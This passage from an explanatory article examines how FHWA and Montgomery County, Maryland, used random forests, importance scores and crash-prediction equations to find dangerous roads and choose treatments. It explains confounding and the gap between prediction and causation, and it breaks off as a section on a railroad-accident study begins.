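| Intersections | All pedestrian crashes; crashes in which a vehicle going straight hits a crossing pedestrian | 2 | An earlier study of Seattle |

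In a typical angle crash, the front of one vehicle hits the side of another. FHWA had no pedestrian counts, so it took the pedestrian results from the Seattle study, which also used random forests. For the other 15 crash types, it built its own forests, often with separate ones for day and night.

The candidate variables included about 20 road features, such as traffic, curve radius and shoulder width, though no state had data on all of them. FHWA added six climate variables from the nearest weather station and 18 census variables from the neighbourhood around each site. The outcome for road segments was crashes per mile.

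FHWA warns that short segments could distort the results. The shortest Washington curves in the data are 0.01 miles long, so a single crash on one counts as 100 crashes per mile, compared with about 16 on a curve of average length.

Measuring crashes per mile could also exaggerate the danger of sharp curves. Suppose two curves each turn a road through 30 degrees, one with a radius of 500 feet and the other 1,000 feet. The sharper curve is half as long, about 0.05 miles against 0.10. If each has one crash, the sharper curve has 20 crashes per mile and the gentler one 10, although a driver runs the same risk on either curve.

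One census column also seems to be mislabelled. Its label says it is the share of adults without a high school diploma, but it averages 54% on Washington's curves, and the true US share is closer to one in ten. The three education columns add up to 100%, so this one probably includes people who went to college but did not finish a degree. The wrong label doesn't stop a forest from using the column, but it will mislead anyone who reads the forest's ranking.

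### What "%IncMSE" measures

FHWA ranked the variables by percentage increase in mean squared error, labelled "%IncMSE". In the forest for daytime run-off-road crashes on Washington's curves, curve radius ranked first with a score of about 40. FHWA explains that removing curve radius from the analysis could increase prediction error by approximately 40%.

The score is permutation importance, which doesn't measure what happens when a variable is removed. A forest retrained without curve radius could partly make up for the loss with speed limit, grade and other variables that differ between winding and straight roads. FHWA repeats the mistake when it lists as a strength of random forests that they show how much the error would rise without a given variable.

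Deleting a column and shuffling it can have very different effects, as the census variables show. In the Ohio data, the share of households with incomes under $50,000 averages 55.0% on curves, the share between $50,000 and $100,000 averages 32.2%, and the share above that averages 12.8%. The three always add up to 100%, so an analyst could delete any one of them without losing information, but shuffling the same column could still raise the error considerably.

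The 40 is probably not a percentage either. The label comes from the randomForest package in R, which by default divides the average rise in error by its standard error, a measure of how much the rise varies from tree to tree. FHWA doesn't mention this division when it explains the score. If the researchers kept the default, a score of 40 means the average rise was 40 times its standard error. If they turned the division off, the score is the rise in squared error itself, which is also not a percentage.

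For example, suppose a forest's mean squared error is 50, and shuffling curve radius raises it to 52. If the standard error of that increase is 0.05, the package reports an importance score of 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40, although the error has risen by only 4%. Growing four times as many trees would halve the standard error and double the score to 80, even though the forest would rely on curve radius no more than before.

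A high scaled score still means that the rise in error is large compared with the variation between trees, so the forest almost certainly uses curve radius. But an agency can't tell from the score how much accuracy depends on curve radius, or compare a score of 40 in one forest with a score of 20 in another.

The ranking also depends on how FHWA coded the variables. The method favours variables that can take many values, such as the census and climate variables, over lane width, shoulder type and terrain, which had only three categories each. FHWA lists this bias among the method's weaknesses. It sorted curve radius into four categories in Ohio but used the radius in feet in Washington, so the variable's ranks in the two states are not comparable.

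### A line through the predictions

An importance score doesn't show whether the forest's predictions rise or fall as a variable increases. To find out, FHWA plotted the predictions against the recorded values of each important variable and fitted a straight line to each graph. It listed a variable as increasing crashes if the line rose and as decreasing them if it fell.

In FHWA's plots, roads with wide shoulders also differ from other roads in traffic, terrain and speed limit, so the slope of the line reflects all those differences. A partial-dependence plot for shoulder width would instead vary only the width and leave traffic and everything else as recorded.

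The tree for the eight fictional road segments did not use the number of lanes, so its partial-dependence plot for lanes was flat. But it predicted no severe crashes on the two-lane segments and severe crashes on half of the four-lane ones. A line through those predictions rises by 0.25 per lane, so FHWA's method would count lanes as a factor that increases crashes, even though the tree doesn't use them. With this one tree, lanes would have an importance score of zero, which would keep them off the list of factors. In a forest, where some trees split on lanes, the score might not exclude them.

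An advantage of FHWA's plots is that every point is a prediction for a real road, so they avoid the impossible combinations of feature values that can appear in partial-dependence plots. But the direction of the line then mostly reflects the records. A line through the actual crash rates would usually slope the same way, so an agency hardly needs a forest to find that direction.

A straight line also can't show a relationship of any other shape. If crashes were most common on shoulders of medium width, the line could be flat even though crashes varied with width. FHWA calls determining the direction and form of these relationships the most challenging part of using random forests. It describes its own approach as relatively simple and recommends that later studies look for better methods.

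### From a ranking to a road treatment

FHWA uses the results in a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose a type of crash to reduce.
2. List its contributing factors.
3. List treatments that might reduce that type of crash.
4. Mark the treatments that address a contributing factor.
5. Mark the treatments that have a crash modification factor, which is an estimate of how much they change the number of crashes.
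6. Choose a treatment.

In FHWA's main example, an agency wants to reduce daytime run-off-road crashes on curves. It takes steep grades and narrow shoulders as the contributing factors and lists 19 possible treatments. Three of them address these factors: reducing the grade, widening paved shoulders and paving unpaved ones. All three have crash modification factors. Reducing the grade costs too much, so the agency decides to pave or widen shoulders.

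The procedure treats an association as a cause. FHWA defines a contributing factor as one associated with more or fewer crashes, and says its report "does not cover the philosophy of causation or causal inference". But step 4 favours a treatment because it changes such a factor, which makes sense only if changing the factor changes the number of crashes.

In the Seattle study, the presence of a traffic signal was associated with more pedestrian crashes of both types, and FHWA lists it as a factor contributing to potential increases. Cities put signals where many people and cars meet, so removing them would hardly make those crossings safer. Engineers would not conclude that signals cause crashes, but they might not notice the same mistake with a less familiar variable.

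Step 4 also favours treatments for factors that the states recorded. FHWA had almost no data on trees, ditches and poles beside the road, or on existing rumble strips (grooves that make a noise when a driver drifts out of the lane). The agency notes that road-safety specialists generally believe roadside hazards matter a great deal for several of these crash types. In the example, removing roadside objects has a crash modification factor but gets no mark in step 4, because the forests could not rank a variable that wasn't in the data.

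FHWA acknowledges that what counts as "addressing" a factor is partly a matter of opinion. Rumble strips are not marked as addressing narrow shoulders in the worked example, but they are in the general tables that follow. Those tables also don't mark roadside improvements at curves as addressing narrow shoulders, although these improvements include adding and widening shoulders, according to FHWA's guide.

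FHWA also suggests a second way to use the factors, which the evidence supports much better. An agency can choose any treatment with a good record, such as rumble strips, and use the factors to decide which roads get it first. This use only requires the factors to predict where crashes will happen.

### Wider shoulders and more crashes

FHWA marked some of the results as counterintuitive because they contradicted what engineers expected. In Washington, steeper grades were associated with fewer night-time run-off-road crashes on both curves and straight sections, but with more daytime ones. In Ohio, heavier traffic was associated with fewer daytime rollovers. The results for shoulder width were the most troublesome, because widening shoulders is a standard remedy for crashes.

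The table shows the number of rural-road analyses in which FHWA listed shoulder width, split by whether wider shoulders went with fewer or more crashes.

| Type of crash | Washington, fewer | Washington, more | Ohio, fewer | Ohio, more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-off-road | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Lane-departure | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollover | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Angle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
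| **Total** | **5** | **7** | **12** | **1** |

In Washington, then, the "counterintuitive" direction was the more common one.

FHWA gives two reasons for publishing such results. Drivers may adapt to a road, for instance by speeding up where a wide shoulder makes them feel safe, so a treatment that should reduce crashes might increase them. Also, few researchers had studied crashes in this much detail, so nobody could be sure which results to expect. FHWA hoped that later studies, perhaps using recordings of ordinary driving, would investigate them.

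It also suggests explanations based on missing data. The records did not show which curves already had warning signs or rumble strips, and agencies tend to install those at dangerous places. In Washington, a shoulder recorded as paved might be paved across only part of its width. None of the states had separate traffic counts for day and night, which might explain the odd results for grades. If few people drive steep roads after dark, those roads will have few crashes at night however dangerous they are.

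FHWA's choice of plot could produce the shoulder result by itself. Highway agencies usually build wider shoulders on busier roads. Suppose a quiet road with a narrow shoulder has one crash per mile, and a road with the same shoulder and twice the traffic would have two. If the busier road instead has a wide shoulder that prevents 10% of its crashes, it has 1.8. A line through the predictions for these roads rises from 1.0 to 1.8 as shoulder width increases, even though the wide shoulder prevents crashes. A partial-dependence plot from an accurate forest would show the 10% drop if the data included some busy roads with narrow shoulders.

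This explanation also fits an odd result from Washington, where wider shoulders went with fewer run-off-road crashes but more head-on and angle crashes. A driver who crosses the centre line is more likely to hit someone on a busier road, so traffic should matter more for head-on and angle crashes than for a single car that runs off the road. FHWA could test the explanation by drawing partial-dependence or accumulated local effects plots from the same forests.

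The counterintuitive results stayed in the report's tables, but FHWA left them out of its advice. The guide marks each factor with a filled circle if it appeared in several states and an open circle if it appeared in one, so an engineer who sees only the guide can't tell a contradicted result from an untested one. Narrow shoulders get an open circle for lane-departure crashes on straight sections, where Ohio and Washington had opposite results. Narrow road surfaces also get one, but only because Washington had no data on surface width.

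In one case, FHWA seems to have reported the expected direction instead of the actual result. Its tables show that wider road surfaces in Ohio were associated with more night-time head-on crashes. The discussion a few pages later reports fewer, and the guide lists narrow surfaces as a contributing factor for head-on crashes. This may be a slip, but it is easy to miss because readers would expect narrow roads to have more of these crashes.

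### Crash modification factors

A crash modification factor is the estimated ratio of crashes with a treatment to crashes without it. If a road would have ten crashes without a treatment, and the treatment has a factor of 0.8, the road should have eight crashes with it. The factor therefore estimates the treatment's causal effect, which an importance score does not measure.

One way to estimate a treatment's effect is to count crashes on the same roads before and after it. The terrain and surrounding neighbourhood stay the same, so they cannot explain a change. But agencies often treat a road after an unusually bad year, when its crashes would probably have fallen anyway. Careful studies correct for this using data from similar untreated roads. Other studies compare treated and untreated roads at a single time, which can go wrong in the same way as FHWA's plots.

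FHWA reports that crash modification factors exist for both widening and paving shoulders, and it counts both among the roadside improvements that have "proven reliably effective" at curves. That evidence should outweigh Washington's rising lines, which come from comparing different roads. A study of one road before and after its shoulder is widened also includes the effect of any drivers speeding up in response.

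For the same reason, the falling lines in Ohio add little to the case for wider shoulders. They come from the same kind of plot as Washington's, and differences in terrain or maintenance can make a wide shoulder look more helpful than it is, just as differences in traffic can make a helpful one look harmful.

Since step 5 already requires evidence about effects, an agency could skip step 4 and compare treatments by their crash modification factors and costs. In the example, 15 of the 19 treatments have such a factor. Step 4 prioritizes three of them on much weaker evidence, which could lead the agency to pass over a cheaper treatment that prevents more crashes.

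Crash modification factors have limits too. FHWA's online collection has more than 5,000 of them, according to the agency's guide, but many come from sites with a history of crashes, or from projects where engineers studied each site first. Nobody knows whether a treatment works as well when an agency applies it to hundreds of ordinary roads. If the $6,000 packages prevented only 1.5% of crashes on those roads, the three roundabouts would have been the better choice. Most of the factors also cover broader groups of crashes than the 17 types.

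Finding out what a treatment does requires applying it to some roads and measuring the result. In undated project slides titled *Identification of Crash Types, Risk Factors, and Countermeasures to Implement Systemic Safety*, the research team invited agencies to put treatments in place for evaluation. Those agencies could measure a treatment's effect by choosing at random which eligible roads to treat first.

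### Consistency as a safeguard

FHWA trusts a result more if it holds across related crash types, across states, and in earlier research. These are sensible checks against chance, because a pattern that comes from a few short road segments in Ohio that happened to have many crashes is unlikely to appear in Washington too.

Agreement across types of crash is weaker evidence than it seems, because the types overlap. Every run-off-road crash is also a lane-departure crash, and so are many head-on crashes and rollovers. When traffic ranks high for both run-off-road and lane-departure crashes, the two rankings come from forests trained partly on the same crashes. Ohio's two sets of results also overlap, because one covers crashes with injuries and the other covers all crashes.

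Agreement between states is better evidence, because the roads and the crashes are different. But it can't reveal an error that affects both states' results. If both states build wide shoulders on busy roads, or both put up warning signs after crashes, the same misleading pattern will appear in both sets of data.

Earlier research is an awkward check for a different reason. FHWA left counterintuitive results out of its advice, which was bound to make the road factors look more consistent with expectations, and then reported that they were generally consistent. It also made exceptions for some expected results. Its tables include a few road variables that missed the top ten, because they made sense to engineers and because shuffling them still raised the error. An irrelevant variable would meet the second condition about half the time by chance. FHWA made no such exceptions for census or climate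 variables.

Together, these checks can make a doubtful result look solid, as happened with the share of trucks on the road. In Washington, a higher share of trucks went with fewer crashes in 14 of the 15 analyses that list it, though engineers would expect the opposite. FHWA did not mark this as counterintuitive, because three earlier studies had found something similar. But the Ohio data had no column for trucks, so the result comes from one state, and at least one of the earlier studies also used Washington data.

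The guide lists a low proportion of trucks in traffic as a contributing factor for eight of the nine types of crash on rural roads. This may be because truck drivers prefer straighter, better-built roads. If so, the proportion of trucks helps to predict crashes, but this does not mean that adding trucks to a road would prevent them.

More traffic and sharper curves are the factors that best pass the checks. Both rank near the top for most types of crash in Ohio and Washington, and engineers have good reasons to expect both to contribute to crashes. An agency can seldom divert traffic, and straightening a curve is expensive, so these factors are mainly useful for deciding which roads to treat first.

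The guide encourages agencies with little data to use these factors. It describes the research as the first known use of random forests for this purpose and mentions several limitations of the research. A more direct way to test whether the results apply in other states would be to train a forest on Ohio's roads, use it to predict crashes on Washington's, and check the predictions against the records. An agency in a third state would learn more from that test than from two lists of factors that partly agree.

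### Grouping and removing the census variables

Because the census variables overlap heavily, FHWA tried a second analysis for Ohio using factor analysis, which replaces correlated variables with a few weighted combinations. For rural roads, it replaced ten variables on education, employment, income and car ownership with three combinations. FHWA then trained the forests again.

The road variables kept their directions for run-off-road crashes, but their ranks moved a good deal.

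| Run-off-road crashes in Ohio | Shoulder width, before | Shoulder width, after | Curve radius, before | Curve radius, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, with injuries | 5th | 7th | 2nd | 5th |
| Day, all | 4th | outside top ten | 2nd | 2nd |
| Night, with injuries | 3rd | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Night, all | 2nd | 4th | 3rd | 7th |

Each of the three combinations could rank higher because they now shared the importance previously spread across ten overlapping columns, not because the shoulders or curves had changed. Some of the movement may also be chance, since two forests grown on the same data rarely give identical rankings. Either way, an agency should not conclude much from whether shoulder width ranked fourth or eleventh.

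The combinations are also hard to interpret. FHWA describes one as less education, high income and fewer cars, an odd description of a neighbourhood. It makes more sense if the column for adults without a diploma includes people with some college education. In most of these forests the combinations rank above shoulder width, but an engineer can't act on them by changing a road.

FHWA also compared the error of forests grown with and without the census variables. This measures the drop-and-refit importance of the whole group, which suits variables with overlapping information better than individual scores do.

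The comparison depends on which cases are used to measure the errors. A lower error on training cases would be no evidence that the census matters, since adding 18 columns of random numbers could also lower it. Out-of-bag cases are fairer, but all the road segments in one neighbourhood share the same 18 census values, which together work almost like an address. A forest can use them to identify a left-out segment's neighbourhood and assign it the crash rate of the segments next to it. To find out whether income or education helps predict crashes elsewhere, FHWA would have to leave out whole neighbourhoods at a time and predict their crash rates.

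## Montgomery County's search for dangerous intersections

Montgomery County, Maryland, a largely suburban county next to Washington, D.C., had more than 59,000 crashes between 2015 and 2019, which killed nearly 150 people. Like FHWA, its planning department wanted to improve dangerous roads before more people were hurt, and it also began with a random forest. But it used the forest only to choose variables, then predicted crashes with regression equations and took its road treatments from research done elsewhere.

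Montgomery Planning's *Predictive Safety Analysis Final Report* (2022) covers more than 16,000 intersections and 30,000 road segments. It broadly follows the method in *Systemic Pedestrian Safety Analysis* (Thomas, Sandt and colleagues, 2018), a national guidebook also known as NCHRP Report 893. The guidebook gives agencies seven steps, starting with choosing which roads and crashes to study and ending with evaluating the treatments.

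Thomas and colleagues also separate crash predictors from risk factors, a distinction that FHWA's term "contributing factor" blurs. A *crash predictor* is anything that helps forecast crashes, whether or not it causes them, while a *risk factor* makes a crash more likely or more severe. A predictor may be useful only as a *surrogate* for something nobody measured, as when the number of households near a road stands in for the number of people walking along it.

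### From 200 variables to an equation

The county collected more than 200 variables on roads, land use and residents. Many measure the same thing at three distances, such as the density of liquor stores within a tenth, a quarter and half a mile. For each of six crash types, the analysts screened the variables with a conditional inference forest, which avoids favouring variables with many possible splits. They kept about a fifth of the variables and used them to fit an equation to the crash records. Each final equation contains 10 to 17 variables.

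Engineers call an equation that predicts crashes from the features of a site a safety performance function. The county's equations have the form

predicted crashes = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where e is about 2.718, the x's are the variables and the b's are coefficients fitted to the records. Because the terms add up in the exponent, each one multiplies the prediction. In the equation for pedestrian crashes after dark, the coefficient for each marked crosswalk is 0.2069, so two more crosswalks multiply the prediction by e^(2 × 0.2069), or 1.51. A traffic signal has a coefficient of 1.0537 and multiplies it by 2.87. An intersection with a signal and four marked crosswalks therefore has 6.6 times as many predicted crashes as an otherwise identical one with neither.

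An engineer can check this arithmetic by hand. But the equation applies the same multiplier everywhere, while a forest could give crosswalks more weight on wide roads than on narrow ones.

### Combining predictions with crash records

An intersection with no crashes in five years may be just as dangerous as one with two, because crashes are rare and partly a matter of luck. Predictions avoid that problem but miss anything absent from the data, such as a blind corner. The county therefore combined the two in an empirical Bayes estimate:

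estimate = w × predicted crashes + (1 − w) × observed crashes

Montgomery Planning explains that the weight w depends on how well the equation predicts and on how many crashes it predicts at the site. The standard formula is

w = 1 / (1 + k × predicted crashes)

where k measures how much the true crash rates differ among sites with the same prediction. If the prediction is μ, luck alone gives the observed count a variance of about μ, and real differences between sites add kμ². The weight on the prediction is luck's share of the total, μ / (μ + kμ²).

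If k is 0.5, an intersection with two predicted crashes and six observed ones gets a weight of 0.5 and an estimate of 4. A quiet intersection with 0.1 predicted crashes and one observed crash gets a weight of 0.95 and an estimate of 0.14, since a single crash there is probably bad luck. *Negative binomial regression*, which estimates k along with the coefficients, is a common way to fit such equations. *Pedestrian and bicycle safety performance functions for segments and intersections*, a national research project, used it too.

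The county calls the combined estimate "crash risk" and used it to rank intersections and road segments. The top 200 intersections are about 1.2% of all intersections, and the top 200 segments are about 0.6% of all segments.

| Crash type | Crashes, 2015–2019 | Killed or severely injured | Share of crash risk in top 200 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, after dark, at intersections | 496 | 86 | 47% |
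| Pedestrian hit by a vehicle going straight, on segments | 418 | 103 | 23% |
| Bicycle, at intersections | 456 | 44 | 25% |
| Left-turn, at intersections | 4,647 | 167 | 46% |
| Straight or angle, motor vehicles at intersections | 6,680 | 178 | 48% |
| Single vehicle, on segments | 3,989 | 199 | 27% |

If these rankings remain accurate in later years, the county can address much of the risk by treating only a few places. But the estimates include the same crashes that the analysts used to fit the equations, so the last column does not test the rankings. The final report does not include a fair test, which would rank places using the records up to 2019 and then count the crashes in later years. Such a test could also compare the county's ranking with a simple ranking by past crashes.

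It reports that 55% of deaths and 46% of severe injuries happened at the top 200 locations, and presents this as evidence that agencies should look beyond crash history. The figures don't support that conclusion, because they measure how much past harm happened at places on the county's list, and past crashes helped put places on that list. Montgomery Planning's web page for the project, *The Predictive Safety Analysis*, repeats the conclusion without the figures.

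### Signals that seem to cause crashes

Several features that engineers install to prevent crashes are associated with more crashes in the county's equations. The table compares these associations with the crash modification factors the county used to estimate the effects of treatments, where a factor below 1 means fewer crashes. The crash types in the two columns often differ, so the directions are easier to compare than the sizes.

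| Feature | In the county's equations | Crash modification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal | 2.9 times as many pedestrian crashes after dark; 5.2 times as many left-turn crashes | 0.614 for all crashes at four-way intersections |
| High-visibility crosswalk | 15% more left-turn crashes for each one | 0.63 for pedestrian crashes in urban areas |
| Street lighting | More single-vehicle crashes where lights are denser | 0.881 for night-time crashes at intersections |
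| Speed limit | 15% more angle crashes for each extra 5 mph | 0.44 for all crashes in rural areas when the limit drops by 5 mph |

Only the speed limit has the same direction in both columns. Someone who interpreted the equations as causal effects would conclude that the county should remove signals, crosswalks and street lights.

Montgomery Planning warned that the results are no reason to avoid signals, cut bus services or discourage dense development. The equations were meant to show where to make improvements, and national research on crash reduction would show which ones to make.

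The report's wording is less careful elsewhere. It says that raising the share of nearby households earning over $100,000 from 64% to 80% "results in a 40% reduction in crashes". The equation does predict about 40% fewer pedestrian crashes on road segments in richer areas, but that comes from comparing different places, not from observing what happened when incomes rose.

### How heavy traffic confounds the comparison

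Heavy traffic is a confounder because it causes crashes and also leads engineers to install signals. A fictional county has 500 intersections, of which 100 are busy and 400 are quiet. A signal prevents 30% of crashes at any intersection, but most signals are at busy ones.

| | With a signal | Crashes at each | Without a signal | Crashes at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 80 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| Quiet | 20 | 0.7 | 380 | 1 |
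| **All** | **100** | **5.74** | **400** | **1.45** |

Intersections with signals have four times as many crashes on average, even though every signal prevents some. The comparison comes out right within each row, because the intersections there are equally busy. To get one figure for the county, an analyst can average the rows using the actual shares of busy and quiet intersections, 20% and 80%:

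with signals everywhere: 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.96

with no signals: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.80

The ratio is 0.7, the true effect.

Montgomery County's equations also adjust for traffic, but signals are still associated with 2.9 times as many pedestrian crashes after dark. One likely reason is that the county did not know the traffic volumes at most of its intersections. It had about 600 counts, each lasting between two hours and seven days. Analysts used these to build further models that estimated daily numbers of pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles on every segment, again after screening the variables with a forest. A consultant judged the counts good enough for this purpose but not perfectly representative, because they had gaps at places such as unsignalised intersections on quiet local roads.

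Errors in these estimates can undo the adjustment. Suppose the fictional county mistakes a quarter of its busy intersections for quiet ones, and that the error rate is the same with or without signals. The "quiet" group now includes 20 busy intersections with signals and only five without. Intersections in that group average 3.85 crashes with a signal and 1.12 without. The same adjustment then gives 4.32 crashes with signals everywhere and 2.45 with none, so signals appear to increase crashes by 76% when they actually prevent 30%.

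Two details of the county's method make this problem worse for signals. Its models for pedestrian and vehicle traffic do not include signals. If an intersection with a signal is busier than its surroundings suggest, its traffic estimate will be too low, and the crash equation can attribute the extra crashes to the signal. The equation for pedestrian crashes after dark also puts all intersections with at least 10,000 vehicles a day in one category. An intersection with 50,000 vehicles a day is more likely to have a signal than one with 10,000, but the equation treats their traffic as equal.

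The published lists of variables for the pedestrian and vehicle models are also almost identical, with the same signs. This may be a copying error. If it isn't, the county estimated pedestrian and vehicle traffic from nearly the same information, so their effects will be hard to separate in the equations.

### When a partial-dependence plot shows an effect

A partial-dependence plot for signals would use the same weighted average as the fictional county example. Zhao and Hastie point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that the plot's formula is the same as back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived to remove confounding.

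For the plot to have a causal meaning, Zhao and Hastie require a model that predicts well and knowledge of what influences what, usually drawn as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram has to show that the other variables in the model meet two conditions:

- They block every confounding path, meaning every route in the diagram that links the variable to the outcome through something that influences the variable.
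- None of them is a consequence of the variable.

The data must also contain cases with and without the feature among otherwise similar places.

Montgomery County's data do poorly on the first condition if the question is how signals affect pedestrian crashes after dark. Traffic is one confounder, and the county measured it badly. Montgomery Planning says the county has sometimes made improvements after a fatal crash or in response to vocal residents. If an intersection got its signal because drivers there can't see people crossing, poor visibility is another confounder, and the equation has no variable for it.

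The analysts recorded many of the road changes made between 2015 and 2019 so they could match each crash to the features present at the time. This keeps them from blaming a new signal for the earlier crashes that led to its installation. But the reasons an intersection was chosen for a signal can still affect how many crashes happen there afterward.

The second condition is a problem because new signals often come with marked crosswalks, and people may walk out of their way to cross at a signal. Crosswalks and pedestrian numbers are therefore partly results of the signal, and holding them fixed hides part of its effect. But pedestrian numbers also influence where engineers put signals, so leaving them out would reintroduce confounding. The county would need pedestrian counts from before each signal was installed.

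Some types of road have enough similar intersections with and without signals to compare, but others don't. Among urban intersections with five or more lanes, 168 have signals and 152 don't. Among suburban intersections with one or two lanes, only 83 of about 11,100 have signals, so the records contain little evidence about signals on ordinary suburban streets.

A partial-dependence plot from a forest trained on these data would therefore probably show the same misleading rise as the equation. A more flexible model would still lack the traffic counts and the reasons for past decisions.

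### Importance scores and treatment effects

Under similar conditions, permutation importance is an average of squared effects. For a perfect model and a yes-or-no variable such as a signal, the formula that Khan and colleagues proved in 2025 becomes

permutation importance = p(1 − p) × (A₁ + A₀)

Here p is the share of places with the feature. A₁ is the average squared effect among places that have it, and A₀ is the average among places that don't.

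In the fictional county, signals prevent 3 crashes at busy intersections and 0.3 at quiet ones. A₁ is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 7.22, A₀ is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.54, and p is 0.2. The importance is 0.16 × 7.75, or 1.24. Because squaring removes the sign, signals that *caused* 3 crashes at busy intersections and 0.3 at quiet ones would have the same importance.

The score also depends on how common the feature is. If only 12 of 16,000 intersections had a new type of crossing, p(1 − p) would be less than 0.001, and the crossing would score close to zero even if it prevented most crashes. An agency that chose treatments by importance score would favour those it already uses widely.

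Real models need a lot of data to get close to these ideal scores. Khan and colleagues tested boosted trees on simulated data in which two variables had a correlation of 0.9. The importance score for one of them was too high with 2,000 to 25,000 training cases and correct only with 50,000. When five other variables largely determined a variable, its score was too low even with 50,000 cases. The county has about 16,000 intersections, and the variables in its data overlap heavily.

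### What the screening can discard

Screening variables with a forest keeps those that help predict crashes, but estimating the effect of a traffic signal requires the variables that influence both signals and crashes. The screening may drop a confounder that adds little to the prediction, and leaving it out would bias the estimated effect. This matters less for ranking intersections, where a good prediction is enough.

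Screening can also discard a feature that has a large effect. The county's equation for straight and angle crashes at four-way intersections does not include signals, although the crash modification factor for signals there is 0.46, meaning they prevent more than half of angle crashes. If signals halve these crashes but are installed at intersections that would otherwise have twice as many, the two effects cancel out and no association appears in the data. The county's averages are consistent with this. On urban roads with five or more lanes, intersections with signals have about six times as many left-turn crashes as those without, but only 1.25 times as many angle crashes.

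The county's forest model left out leading pedestrian intervals, which let people start crossing before cars get a green light, because too few intersections had them. It also left out signal timing and turning lanes because the county had no countywide data on them.

The analysts' expectations also shaped the results. They first tried to model straight and angle crashes at all intersections, then limited the analysis to four-way intersections because the data had not led to "an intuitive model". There may be good reasons to separate four-way intersections from others. But because the analysts narrowed the data to get an intuitive model, the result looking sensible is not evidence that it is right. The same is true of the factors FHWA selected.

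The screening also makes the final equations look more certain than they are. With 200 variables, some will appear related to crashes by chance, and retesting them on the same records won't show which ones. Income enters one equation as the share of households earning over $100,000 within a quarter of a mile, and another as the share earning over $200,000 within half a mile. These income cutoffs and distances may just be the ones that happened to fit best.

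### Treatments from national research

The county took its treatments from outside research, so these gaps did not limit what it could recommend. The equation for pedestrian crashes after dark does not include lighting, for example, but the county still lists lighting as a treatment for those crashes. Under FHWA's procedure, lighting would get no mark for addressing a contributing factor.

The county built a tool that estimates what each treatment would achieve. To evaluate a new signal, the tool uses the equation to predict crashes at the intersection as it is now, then multiplies that number by the signal's crash modification factor, which accounts for the signal's effect. Changing "no signal" to "signal" in the equation would instead raise the predicted number of pedestrian crashes.

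One example compares three ways to spend about $350,000 to reduce straight and angle crashes. A longer all-red interval keeps the lights red in every direction for slightly longer between greens.

| | Longer all-red interval | All-way stop signs | New traffic signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections treated | 116 | 70 | 1 |
| Crashes prevented in a year | 256 | 31 | 5 |
| Cost per crash prevented | $1,400 | $11,300 | $73,800 |

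The figure of 256 is uncertain because it depends mostly on raw crash counts, which overstate the benefit at intersections that had unusually many crashes by chance. The 200 highest-ranked intersections have a total of about 420 straight and angle crashes a year. The county assumes that the longer interval prevents 20.2% of crashes, so treating all 200 intersections would prevent only about 85 of these. The rest of the benefit must come from other types of crash, for which the county had no equations and used the raw counts.

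The county also had no records of existing all-red times, so some of the 116 signals may already have long ones. Montgomery Planning says engineers need to review each site before applying a treatment.

Some of the factors come from settings quite different from the county's. The one for high-visibility crosswalks comes from a study of school crosswalks in San Francisco, but the county applies it to crashes after dark, when few children are walking to school. The factor of 0.614 for signals comes from two-lane rural and suburban roads in North Carolina, whereas the county considers new signals for roads with more than four lanes and over 20,000 vehicles a day. The factors are still much better evidence of whether a treatment helps than the equations are, but the size of the benefit on the county's roads is uncertain.

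### Income, race and age

Every equation includes at least one variable describing the people who live nearby. A higher concentration of Latino residents is associated with more bicycle crashes, and a higher concentration of African American residents with more single-vehicle crashes. Higher household income is associated with fewer crashes in five of the six equations.

Montgomery Planning cautions that this does not mean some groups drive or walk less safely. It had no data on the race or income of the people in the crashes, so the equations could not have supported a claim about their behaviour. It suggests that the variables probably stand in for features of the roads or surroundings that it didn't measure, which is plausible but untested. Another possible explanation is that people in poorer areas walk more than the county estimates.

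The county recommends giving priority to areas with many low-income or minority residents, which regional planners call Equity Emphasis Areas. These areas contain less than 20% of the county's intersections and road segments but had 32% of its crashes, and their average rate of fatal crashes was 160% higher than elsewhere. These figures come from the crash records, so the county could choose where to work without relying on the equations.

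A neighbourhood variable does less harm here than in Philadelphia, where it could put a person under stricter supervision. A high score in Montgomery County usually leads to better crossings or lighting. Speed cameras are an exception because they lead to fines, so the county should be more careful about letting residents' race or income influence where it installs cameras.

### From the analysis to the roads

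Montgomery Planning told the county's Planning Board in its *Predictive Safety Analysis Briefing* (2022) that the results could guide construction budgets, neighbourhood plans and the conditions on new developments. The department published a ranked list of candidate sites for each treatment but left the choice of projects to the county's engineers and elected officials.

Four years later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, presented the project as a success. Its *Safe System Case Study*, published in July 2026, praises the county for looking at its whole road network instead of "chasing crashes". It also says that the analysis helps explain why severe crashes occur. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the equations predict crashes of all severities and the county warned against treating their variables as causes.

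The case study suggests that the county build the analysis into its process for choosing projects, use more of the cheap treatments, and specifically identify places at high risk of serious or fatal crashes. This implies that the county had not yet made full use of the results. IIHS gives no figures for how many sites the county has treated or how many crashes the treatments have prevented.

Montgomery Planning had proposed before-and-after studies of treated sites, which could supply those figures. Some sites will have ranked high partly through bad luck, so the empirical Bayes estimate would be a fairer baseline than the raw count.

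## Ranking the causes of railroad accident losses with boosted trees

In *Ranking Risk Factors in Financial Losses From Railroad Incidents*, Dhingra, Bridgelall and colleagues (2023) studied why some past railroad accidents cost more than others, whereas FHWA and Montgomery County tried to predict where crashes would happen. Dhingra's team ranked the variables in a boosted-tree model by a score called gain and concluded that railroads should prioritize running more trains on lines with signals.

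### The accidents and the six methods

US railroads must report every accident whose damage exceeds a set amount ($10,700 in 2019). Dhingra and colleagues studied about 12,500 freight-train accidents from 2004 to 2018 on Class I railroads, the country's largest. They measured loss as damage to trains, signals, track and roadbed in 2018 prices, leaving out cargo, delays and emergency response. They also removed outliers at both ends, apparently including the most expensive 5% of accidents, which railroads most want to avoid.

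They compared six methods by repeatedly training each on nine-tenths of the training data and predicting the losses in the remaining tenth. R² is the share of the variation in losses that a model accounts for.

| Method | R² | Average error | Training time |
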